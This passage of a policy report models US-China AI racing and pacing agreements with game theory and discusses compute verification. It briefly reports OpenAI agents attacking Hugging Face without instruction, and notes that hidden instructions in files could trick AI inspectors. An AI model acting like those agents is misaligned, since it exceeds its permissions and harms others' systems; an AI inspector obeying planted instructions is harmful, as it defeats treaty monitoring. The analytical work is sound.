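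The behaviour in Geneva supports the sceptics, and so do the documents accompanying DeepSeek's V4 model, which don't mention safeguards common in the United States. Against them, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites official Chinese statements going back to 2023. In April 2026 Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Yi Zeng, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, told an audience at the US Capitol that countries should regulate AI and perhaps slow it down. Chinese diplomats have also suggested a pause. But China is behind, so its proposals don't show how it would behave if it were ahead.

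In late August, Chinese state television set out what observers took to be Beijing's conditions for talks: the two sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules work on its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably fears an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears its own companies, which it believes it controls. If so, Chinese officials share Amodei's assumption with the countries reversed, which would make a moratorium just as unstable.

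| Comparison | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| If the other side races, is it better to race too? (P against S) | Yes, according to Bessent and Johnson | Probably, since officials resist limits that might leave China behind |
| Is joint restraint better than a race between both? (R against P) | Unclear; Trump's remarks suggest not | Probably, if the terms are equal |
| Is joint restraint better than racing alone? (R against T) | Unclear; Trump's remarks suggest not | Unknown |

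### Is China racing towards AGI?

The table assumes that China wants to build superintelligence. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races" rather than one. He said the United States concentrates on AGI, while China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. Sullivan likewise thinks Chinese officials are less "AGI-pilled" than Americans and therefore found talk of losing control abstract.

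Some Chinese strategists do seem to have a different goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 proposal, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, wants China to prevail by supplying developing countries with cheap open-source AI. Di recommends subsidies and a "land-grabbing" approach to markets, even at a loss. This plan for winning customers could succeed without anyone building superintelligence.

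Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China's position is a strategic choice. He says that heads of Chinese laboratories complain openly about a shortage of computing power, and that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Their despair suggests that they want to win the AI race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

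Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Carnegie, says that many people in American AI cannot believe China isn't pursuing AGI, and wonder whether there is a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". He also points to a shortage of money. When OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. A country short of chips and capital would concentrate on applications either way, so we can't tell from China's current spending whether it wants AGI. We would learn more if these shortages eased and we could see how China used the extra computing power.

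If China does care little about building superintelligence, its W is small. With W at 2 instead of 10 and the other values unchanged, its threshold falls from 10% to about 2%. At a 5% risk, racing alone would then be worth −2.6 to China, so China would keep a moratorium if the United States did too.

With W still at 10, the United States would get 5 from racing alone at the same risk. Bessent's argument that the Chinese won't pause would no longer apply, but the United States would race anyway. China would then have to choose between −14 for staying out and −8.3 for joining (own calculation). To avoid defeat, it would join a race it didn't want, and American officials would take this as proof that China had wanted to race all along.

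A China uninterested in superintelligence also has little to offer in a deal, because it would only be giving up a project it wasn't pursuing. The Americans would be making the only real sacrifice. Chinese leaders might also change their minds, and a promise based on the belief that superintelligence is impossible or unimportant would then weaken.

### When both sides would prefer to stop

In the games so far, each government has known the other's payoffs. Game theorists call a player's payoffs and beliefs its "type" when the other players can't observe them. Suppose each government would keep a moratorium if the other did, but thinks there is a probability t that the other is a type that would race regardless, perhaps because the other government thinks its own AI is safe. Each government can then be at most 1 − t confident that the other will hold back.

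With the usual values and a 12% chance of losing control, the payoffs are:

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −19.6, −2 |
| Race | −2, −19.6 | −10.8, −10.8 |

This is a stag hunt. If t is 25% and a rival of the other type is certain to hold back, holding back brings 0 three times out of four and −19.6 otherwise, an average of −4.9. Racing averages −4.2. Both governments therefore race and get −10.8 each, although both would have kept a moratorium, which would have given each of them 0. The same happens at any t above about 19%. If the risk of losing control were 20%, a t of 25% would not make them race, because holding back would average −6.5 and racing −12 (own calculation).

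Even this is optimistic, because a rival that would prefer to stop may race out of fear. Suppose that at the 12% risk the Americans put t at only 10%, but the Chinese put it at 25%. The Chinese government will then race even if it wants restraint, and the Americans will race too if they understand its doubts. Both sides therefore need to be reassured, because suspicion on one side can be enough to make both race.

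If officials believe what they say in public, t is very high on both sides. Bessent says flatly that the Chinese won't pause, and Ma says much the same about American companies. Trump's slogan gives a Chinese analyst good reason to think he would race regardless. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, sees a persistent lack of strategic trust in arms control, though the two countries still have a strong incentive to explore cooperation.

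### Jervis and Kydd

Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Those states respond with steps of their own, and everyone can end up in more danger even if no one wanted to attack.

Jervis argues that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and the two look the same.

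AI may come close to that case. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that a model that advances science and economic growth can also help produce lethal effects, whereas nuclear power and nuclear weapons are fairly easy to tell apart. It is less certain that attack has the advantage. It would if the first superintelligence could stop all others, as Ikaxas assumes, but the dilemma is milder if a close follower could still defend itself, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think.

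American officials can see chip controls as a way to preserve a safety margin, while Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that each country wants to stop the other from controlling a technological "chokepoint". She says that if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, Beijing will ask what that cooperation would look like. The Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

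Accidents can have the same effect as deliberate steps. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. If an American company's runaway agents damaged a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might conclude that the United States was attacking as well as racing.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that states can escape this kind of mistrust by reassuring each other with costly signals, which are gestures that a sincere state would find worthwhile but a state planning to cheat would not. He applies this to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in missiles and, in 1988, announced large troop reductions without asking for anything in return. Western leaders gradually concluded that a state bent on expansion would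 not have done this.

The running example shows how much a government must give up for a gesture to prove that it is sincere. Suppose both sides will race unless one makes a gesture that convinces the other to hold back. A sincere government that puts the risk of losing control at 12% gains 10.8, because its payoff rises from −10.8 to 0. A government that puts the risk at 5% and intends to cheat gains 9.5, because its payoff rises from −4.5 to 5. The gesture therefore separates them only if making it lowers a government's payoff by between 9.5 and 10.8, which is a narrow range. The upper limit rises with the sincere government's estimate of the risk, and reaches 18 if that estimate is 20% (own calculation).

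These figures assume that the gesture is an equal sacrifice for both types. A better gesture would be a greater sacrifice for a cheat, such as giving up some of the computing power it would need to win. China could restrict its open models, and some experts think Xi's remarks about control hinted at this. That would be a real sacrifice, because China hopes to spread those models around the world, but it would have more to do with misuse than with the race to superintelligence.

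In its second condition, state television in effect asks the United States for a gesture that a government intending to race would be unwilling to make. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. But these are the acts of individual states, so they show little about what the federal government, which would sign a deal, intends. The Center also wants both countries to publish their research on controlling AI. It argues that the United States would benefit from publishing some safety practices even if China published nothing. That makes publication sensible but a poor signal of intent, since a government that intended to race could do it too.

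### Mythos and Hugging Face

A shock that raised both governments' estimates of q at once could help where gestures fail. Two events in 2026 might have done so. In April, Anthropic announced that it could not release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding holes in computer defences. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Mythos changed official behaviour quickly. American officials said alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Sullivan had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier dialogue and found them uninterested. In May he said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Chinese state media were sceptical at first but later wrote of the model's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities".

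But a model that is very good at hacking can be dangerous while it does exactly what its owner wants. Mythos was better evidence of how AI could help or harm a government than of how likely a developer was to lose control. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), writing from a Chinese research institute, expected the breakthrough to intensify geopolitical competition. Bessent made his remark about America's biggest AI risk in June, two months after the announcement.

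The Hugging Face attack is directly relevant to q because nobody had told the agents to carry it out. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like, and thinks that honestly showing China what happened would be a good way to influence the country. In late August, however, Bessent's agenda for talks was about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a problem of misuse. According to the Center for American Progress, the United States also suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Bessent ruled out a pause less than two months after the attack.

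Trump warned that AI "may be too super" even later, after growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Judging from history, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University sees little hope of real momentum before a tragic accident. He cites the global standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown.

A frightening event can make a deal harder if it also shows how much the technology is worth. Suppose the Chinese government starts with little interest in superintelligence, setting W at 2 and the risk at 5%. Its risk estimate is above its threshold of about 2%, so it would keep a moratorium that the United States kept. Then, after seeing an American model, it decides that superintelligence is both more dangerous and far more valuable than it had thought, and raises its estimate of the risk to 8% and W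 to 10. Its threshold is now 10%, which is above its risk estimate, so it would break the moratorium despite being more frightened (own calculation).

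## What a leader and a follower would both accept

In the running example so far, each country has had an even chance of winning if both race. But the United States has about seven times China's computing power and a lead of six to nine months, so American officials can reasonably expect better odds. Suppose the United States would win four times out of five.

The odds affect only P, the payoff when both sides race. If the winner keeps control of its AI, the leader now gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 with probability 0.2, for an average of 6. The follower averages −6. With the other values unchanged:

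Leader: P = 6(1 − q) − 90q

Follower: P = −6(1 − q) − 90q

The leader's P is positive when q is below 6/96, or 6.25%. The table shows how this changes each side's game (own calculation).

| Chance of losing control | Race alone (either side) | Both hold back | Both race: leader | Both race: follower | Leader's game | Follower's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 1.2 | −10.2 | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
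| 8% | 2 | 0 | −1.7 | −12.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −13.2 | −22.8 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

Below 6.25% the leader wants no deal, because it expects to gain from a race. Between 6.25% and 10% it would prefer joint restraint to a race but would break the agreement. Above 10% it would keep to a moratorium if the follower did too. The follower always prefers joint restraint to a race it will probably lose.

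A bigger lead widens the range of risk estimates that produce deadlock, but only up to a point. A leader that would win nine times out of ten wants no deal if it puts the risk below about 8%. If it were certain to win, the threshold would be 10%. The threshold can't go higher, because racing against a rival is never worth more than racing unopposed. A government that puts the risk above 10% therefore wants a deal however far ahead it is, so the American lead doesn't defeat Ikaxas's argument above that threshold.

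Fear of defeat also shrinks the deadlock. If losing to China would be four times as bad as winning would be good, a one-in-five chance of defeat cancels out a four-in-five chance of victory, and the leader prefers joint restraint at any level of risk. If losing would be "game over", as Bessent said, that is a reason to want both countries to stop, even if the odds favour America.

### If a lone follower can fail

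The table assumes that a country racing alone always wins, which is a strong assumption about a follower. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to escape the wind, because they learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also thinks that people who expect American pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities.

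If a country tries to build superintelligence and fails, the effect on the game depends on what happens next. If China broke a moratorium and had only a 50% chance of building superintelligence, its payoff for racing alone would halve, to 2.5 at a 5% risk and −5 at a 20% risk. The risk threshold would stay at 10%, because halving a payoff doesn't change its sign.

The result is different if the United States notices that China has broken the moratorium, restarts its own work and sometimes wins. Suppose that China's head start would let it win six times out of ten. Racing alone is then worth 2(1 − q) − 90q to China, and its threshold falls from 10% to about 2% (own calculation), while the American threshold stays at 10%. If the risk is between these thresholds, China would keep a moratorium as long as the United States did. The United States, as the leader, would break it even if China kept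 it, although the usual question in Washington is whether China would cheat.

This protection weakens with time. A leader that had stopped for years might have lost its research teams, and a follower working alone would eventually be able to make progress without copying anyone.

### Freeze the lead or let the follower catch up

So far R has been 0 for both sides, which assumes that a stop would leave them equal. In practice, the terms of a deal decide who is ahead while it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something close to a freeze at present levels. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but everyone would keep access to today's applications. The country with better applications and more chips would presumably keep much of its advantage.

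In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist says he reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark from an unnamed person proves little about Chinese policy, but it expresses a fear that the weaker party could lose even if both sides keep an agreement, and inspections can't remove that fear.

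Suppose that being ahead in today's AI is worth 3 to the United States and −3 to China, compared with being level. Each side keeps a deal when q is above (W − R)/(W + D), which gives these thresholds (own calculation):

| Terms | United States keeps the deal above | China keeps the deal above |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 7% | 13% |
| China catches up, then both stop | 10% | 10% |

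A freeze makes the American promise more reliable and the Chinese promise less reliable. At a 15% risk, both countries would keep either deal, but the United States would prefer the freeze and China would prefer the deal that lets it catch up. They could fail to agree on which deal to make, even though both would lose far more in a race than the 3 points at stake in that choice. A race at that risk is worth −8.4 to the United States and −18.6 to China.

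The United States also has to consider what happens if the deal collapses. After a freeze, the race would resume with the old odds. If the deal had let China catch up, the odds would be even and a race would be worth −13.5 to each side, which is 5.1 worse for the United States and 5.1 better for China than at the old odds. The United States could therefore want to keep its lead as protection against a broken deal, even if it has no wish to dominate. China would also have less to lose by breaking the deal once it had caught up.

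Under pacing, unequal odds cause trouble even without a dispute over terms, because one side still wins. Take the agreement that cut the risk from 20% to 5% and passed easily when the odds were even. If both sides pace, the leader now gets 1.2 and the follower gets −10.2. A lone racer that is certain to win gets −10, so the follower would do slightly better by cheating. But if a cheating follower would win only three times out of four, the leader would otherwise win at the slower pace, with a 5% risk of losing control, and the follower would get −14. Cheating would then be worth 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−14) = −11, so the follower would do better by pacing (own calculation). A pacing deal can therefore depend on how hard it is for the follower to win by cheating.

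### What a longer lead buys

Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" while they slow down, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. IFP likewise recommends extending the American lead to gain "more time and leverage" for managing the risks of automated AI research, though time and leverage affect the payoffs differently.

A leader with time to spare can lower its own risk. Suppose a comfortable lead lets American companies cut their chance of losing control from 20% to 8%, while a Chinese project stays at 20%. If the United States still has a four-in-five chance of winning, a race is worth −3.6 to it instead of −13.2 (own calculation). As in the earlier example with these risks, the United States would also break a moratorium that China kept. Using a lead this way could still leave the world safer than a careless race would,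 but it replaces a deal and makes one harder to keep.

Leverage works by lowering the follower's P, its payoff from a race. If controls on China raised the American chance of winning from 80% to 90%, a race at 20% risk would be worth −24.4 to China instead of −22.8. China would have more reason to want a deal, but the United States would have less, because its payoff from a race would rise from −13.2 to −11.6. T and R would stay the same, so neither side would be more likely to keep the deal. The controls would make China more likely to keep it only if they also made it harder for China to win by cheating.

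IFP makes another suggestion that would help directly with R. It defines pacing as a response to specific warning signs. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have an incentive to move computing power and staff into new applications or safety work. A country that can still profit from its existing AI gives up less by holding back. This would probably help the leader most, because it has more computing power to redirect.

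### Goldstein and Salib's argument from DeepSeek

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, think a deal is more likely when a lead disappears. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they were replying to Americans who had taken the Chinese company's success as a reason to race harder. Amodei was one of them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he thought that success made export controls "even more existentially important".

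They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. It may be rational to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts at mile zero, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race. As the odds approach even, each side's expected gain falls and the spread of possible results widens, so a country that dislikes risk has less reason to keep racing.

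The running example supports half of this. At a 5% risk, a race is worth 1.2 to a leader that wins four times out of five, but −4.5 to each of two equal rivals. Parity therefore ends the deadlock. But T, the payoff from racing alone, is still 5, so the two rivals are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Cancelling the footrace is easy to recommend because, in the story, neither runner can agree to cancel and then run anyway.

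Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that the race may have "momentum", meaning that each extra step ahead is worth more than the last. That could happen if AI sped up the growth that pays for further AI. They answer that momentum gives two equal rivals little reason to race, because the first steps away from a tie are worth the least and the other side can match them. This is a good answer when the rivals are level, but by the same reasoning a country that is already well ahead should race harder. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the fundamental question in the debate over American technology controls is whether AI that builds its own successors would give the frontrunner a decisive lead. If it would, Goldstein and Salib's 2025 argument gives the United States little reason to stop while it is still ahead.

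Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that a country that falls behind may attack while it still can. In the example, at a 5% risk, little more than a 1% chance of a war as bad as losing control would be enough to cancel the leader's entire expected gain from the race (own calculation).

### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) rejects disarmament as a model for AI. Giving up missiles frees money for housing or schools, but giving up advanced AI also means losing its medical and economic benefits. Because software can be copied at almost no cost, a leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. However, the leader might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

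The proposed solution is an AI laboratory, jointly owned by the United States and China, that stays the best in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have one American and one Chinese chief executive. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into a version for each country. The two countries would split the computing power for running AI roughly equally.

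The proposal raises R for both sides. If it gives each country half the value of winning and, because neither has to hurry, cuts the chance of losing control from 5% to 2%, cooperation is worth 3.1 to each (own calculation). A leader that would refuse a moratorium because it expects 1.2 from a race should prefer this. But a successful secret project would still be worth 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma unless the joint laboratory can beat any such project. Goldstein and Salib think it could, because the most powerful systems will need large, conspicuous facilities, and each side would only have to watch for models better than the shared one.

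If Google, Anthropic and Alibaba continue at full speed, the joint laboratory can't both stay ahead of them and take the extra time that was supposed to make it safer. To do both, it would need a limit on everyone else's work, which is much of what a pacing agreement would have to achieve anyway.

By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72% of the world's computing power and China has 10%. Dividing their combined total equally would leave each with 41%, so the leader would also have to give up a lot, more than two-fifths of its stock. The real transfer would be smaller, because the proposal covers only the computing power used for running models. Still, equal shares would be much easier to accept if the two countries already had similar amounts of computing power.

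### Sharing benefits or chips

A less ambitious deal would leave the laboratories separate and promise the loser a share of the gains. In the pacing example, the follower was slightly better off cheating. If the winner had to hand over half the value of winning, the follower's payoff from pacing would rise from −10.2 to about −7.4, and the leader's would fall from 1.2 to about −1.7. Both are better than −10, so both sides would keep the deal. A share of one-twentieth would be just enough (own calculation). If the winner can share a model without losing anything, as Goldstein and Salib argue, the loser might gain more than the winner gives up.

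But the winner would share the benefits only after winning, when it would have the only superintelligence and might have no reason to keep its word. A follower would therefore have more trust in benefits that arrive before the race is won, such as chips.

Chips raise R for China, but they also improve its chance of winning, whether both countries race or China cheats alone. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the United States limit the second effect by approving only chips that match the performance of those China can already make in commercial quantities, and by restricting how many it can buy. China would get more computing power without benefiting from faster American progress in chip design. These limits would make the offer less valuable to a government that wants to catch up.

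The United States has already given away some of what it might have offered China. Trump won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering more advanced American chips, then allowed their sale six weeks later. In December, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that he did not seem to have received anything from China in return. China's interest in the chips was also limited. It has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips to develop its own industry, according to NDTV, although Chinese companies still rent the best American chips in overseas data centres.

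Supervised rental might be a better offer than sales, because the supplier can cut off access if China breaks the deal. Rhodium tested a scenario in which Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. The United States would have seven times the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027, but only three or five times as much by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes.

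### Throttling trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal.

Such a threat lowers T for China. If China faced a trade penalty worth 5 for racing while the United States held back, its threshold for keeping a freeze would fall from 13% to 8% (own calculation). R would stay at −3. China would keep the deal because breaking it had become worse. It would also have a strong reason to reduce its dependence on American trade.

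The threat must apply only while the United States is also holding back. A follower with a one in five chance of winning gains less than 4 by joining a race that the leader has started. A penalty of 5 for racing under any circumstances would therefore keep China out even while the United States raced ahead. Chinese officials would notice that the United States could use a tool for enforcing restraint to win the race, and they would want some proof of which use Washington intended.

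Recent history gives China reason to doubt the threat. The two countries escalated their trade restrictions in 2025 and then rolled them back. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then held off on new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A trade war would therefore lower the American payoff too, and could slow the AI industry that the threat was meant to protect.

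### Are export controls leverage or a sign of hostility?

Export controls have the same problem as trade threats, except that they are already in force. Supporters of the controls think they give China a reason to negotiate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department arms-control expert thinks Beijing is not very willing to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety, so he doesn't expect dialogue alone to achieve much.

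The possible leverage is large. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six to one to twelve to one. Controls on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print circuits on chips, might do more in the long run. *The Case for DUV Controls*, from the ChinaTalk podcast, cites a projection that stopping exports of chipmaking tools now could leave China making about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That projection is for a decade from now and comes from a think tank whose founder was promoting its work on the podcast. For 2030, Rhodium estimates that the American advantage under strict controls would be between five to one and seventeen to one, depending on Chinese production.

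Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the leverage will last. Smugglers have reportedly moved chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and developers can increasingly improve models through better algorithms instead of more computing power. Charles Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities by deepening the dependence that motivates it. If he is right, the controls raise both the cost of competing and W for China, and a higher W makes a deal harder to keep.

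Controls also signal what the United States wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the Biden administration's measures as an attempt to undermine China's ability to make advanced chips and to cut its firms off from AI hardware. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Anthropic says the task is "not to make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, which a Chinese reader could take as a plan to win. According to Sputnik, Ma Jihua told the Global Times that American companies' talk of slowing down was itself a way to pressure China.

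Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a government that wanted a deal and a government that wanted to win would both impose controls. An offer to relax the controls in return for restraint that the United States could check would tell them apart, because a government set on winning would be reluctant to make it. Amodei wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China on safety, so his plan doesn't include that offer. Controls that will never be lifted can still make cheating harder, but they can't reward China for complying, and they leave it permanently in second place, which it is likely to reject.

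US export controls haven't prevented talks with China. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the November rule on overseas data centres was meant to tighten weak controls without overly antagonising China before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead. Trading them away in a deal would be harder. GZERO expects Congress to add more controls to the annual defence bill, and a president generally can't promise on his own to lift restrictions set by law.

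## How sure each side must be that the other complies

Terms that suit both countries are not enough for a deal. A stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both sides cooperate and one in which neither does, so each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to comply.

### The required confidence

Let p be the probability, in one side's judgement, that the other side holds back. Holding back then brings an average of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing brings pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when p is above the required confidence:

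(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A side loses P − S if it holds back while its rival races, and R − T if it races when its rival would have kept the deal. If the first loss is three times the second, a side must be at least 75% sure that its rival will keep the deal before it holds back.

In the simple model, with even odds and L equal to W, the formula becomes (1 − q)W / (qD). At the 10% threshold it equals 100%, so a side would need to be certain. The figure then falls quickly as the danger rises (own calculations, with W = 10 and D = 90):

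| Chance of losing control | Even odds, L = 10 | Even odds, L = 30 | Leader with a 0.8 chance of winning, L = 10 | Follower with a 0.2 chance, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 88% | 64% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% | 73% | 40% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 56% | 24% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 44% | 17% |

In the first case, a government that thought its rival was as likely to comply as not would hold back only if it put the risk above about 18%.

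Greater fear of defeat raises the confidence each side needs, although it had no effect on the threshold q*. Tripling L raises the required confidence at a 20% risk from 44% to 62%. If L is 1,000, the extreme value used earlier to represent Hunter Ash's view of defeat, the required confidence is about 98%. Someone who shares that view can still want both countries to stop, but will ask for nearly perfect evidence that the other country has stopped.

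The leader needs more assurance than the follower, because it has more to gain by joining a race that the other side has started. At a 20% risk, the United States would have to be 56% sure that China would comply, while China would need to be only 24% sure that the United States would.

Inspectors can't observe compliance directly. They can only look for cheating, and finding none is more reassuring if they were likely to catch it. Suppose a government starts out 50% sure that its rival is complying and needs to be 81% sure. A clean inspection is enough if the inspectors had at least a 77% chance of catching cheating. If the government starts out only 25% sure, the inspectors need a 92% chance. At a 20% risk, the government needs to be only 44% sure, and a 58% chance is enough even if it starts out 25% sure (own calculations). These figures assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm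 and would catch cheating in time to matter.

### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the declared computing work happen as described? Did that work obey the rules? Are the known data centres doing any undeclared work? Are there data centres that nobody has declared? A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a breach on three of these questions but only 30% on the fourth, their chance of catching that government would be about 30%.

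Most proposals approach these questions by tracking computing power, because large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips. Algorithms and data are hard to track because they take up almost no physical space, and electricity has too many other uses to be a reliable sign of AI work.

### Counting the chips

A few companies control the supply of leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They expect this to work today, but they leave aside legal and commercial obstacles and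 don't model how the United States and China would check each other. China makes some of its own chips, so American inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for several very large secret projects. If no new chips could escape tracking, however, inspectors would need to search thoroughly for old ones only once, when the agreement began.

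*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that intelligence agencies and police search for chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, power data and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody could then keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The MIRI researchers reject voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips.

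### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre without the host country's permission, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and gives off all of it as heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have cooling towers. Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller sites.

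The table shows that smaller sites have weaker visible signs. The last column gives this report's estimate of how long each site would take to exceed the MIRI proposal's limit of 10^24 operations per training run. The estimate assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
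|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months |

Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to examine one by one, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power on that scale. A 100-chip site would be hard to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. Inspectors would also need the local power company's records, which a cheating government could withhold or falsify.

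The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also stress that the 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could hide a data center under the sea. A country could put 100,000 H100s there, but only in demanding conditions. Heat sensors would rarely find them, so the paper suggests listening with underwater microphones and watching for maintenance work. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and builders could pass off the construction as mining, but once running it would probably be easier to detect than an underwater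 one.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out how the chips are being used. An agreement might allow inference (running a finished model) but not training. Baker et al. and IFP describe several ways to tell the two apart.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | A dishonest supplier or a skilled hacker could defeat it | Stronger designs, and replacements for insecure chips |
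| Network taps | A device reads the data passing between chips | Proving that the chips did nothing else is an unsolved problem | Devices that both sides trust |
| Power meters and spot checks | Meters estimate the total work, and a trusted computer repeats a sample of it | A developer could disguise training as inference | Tamper-proof meters and a trusted set of computers |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system reads secret files, gives a short answer and then has its memory wiped | Hidden instructions in the files could trick it | Better protection against such tricks |

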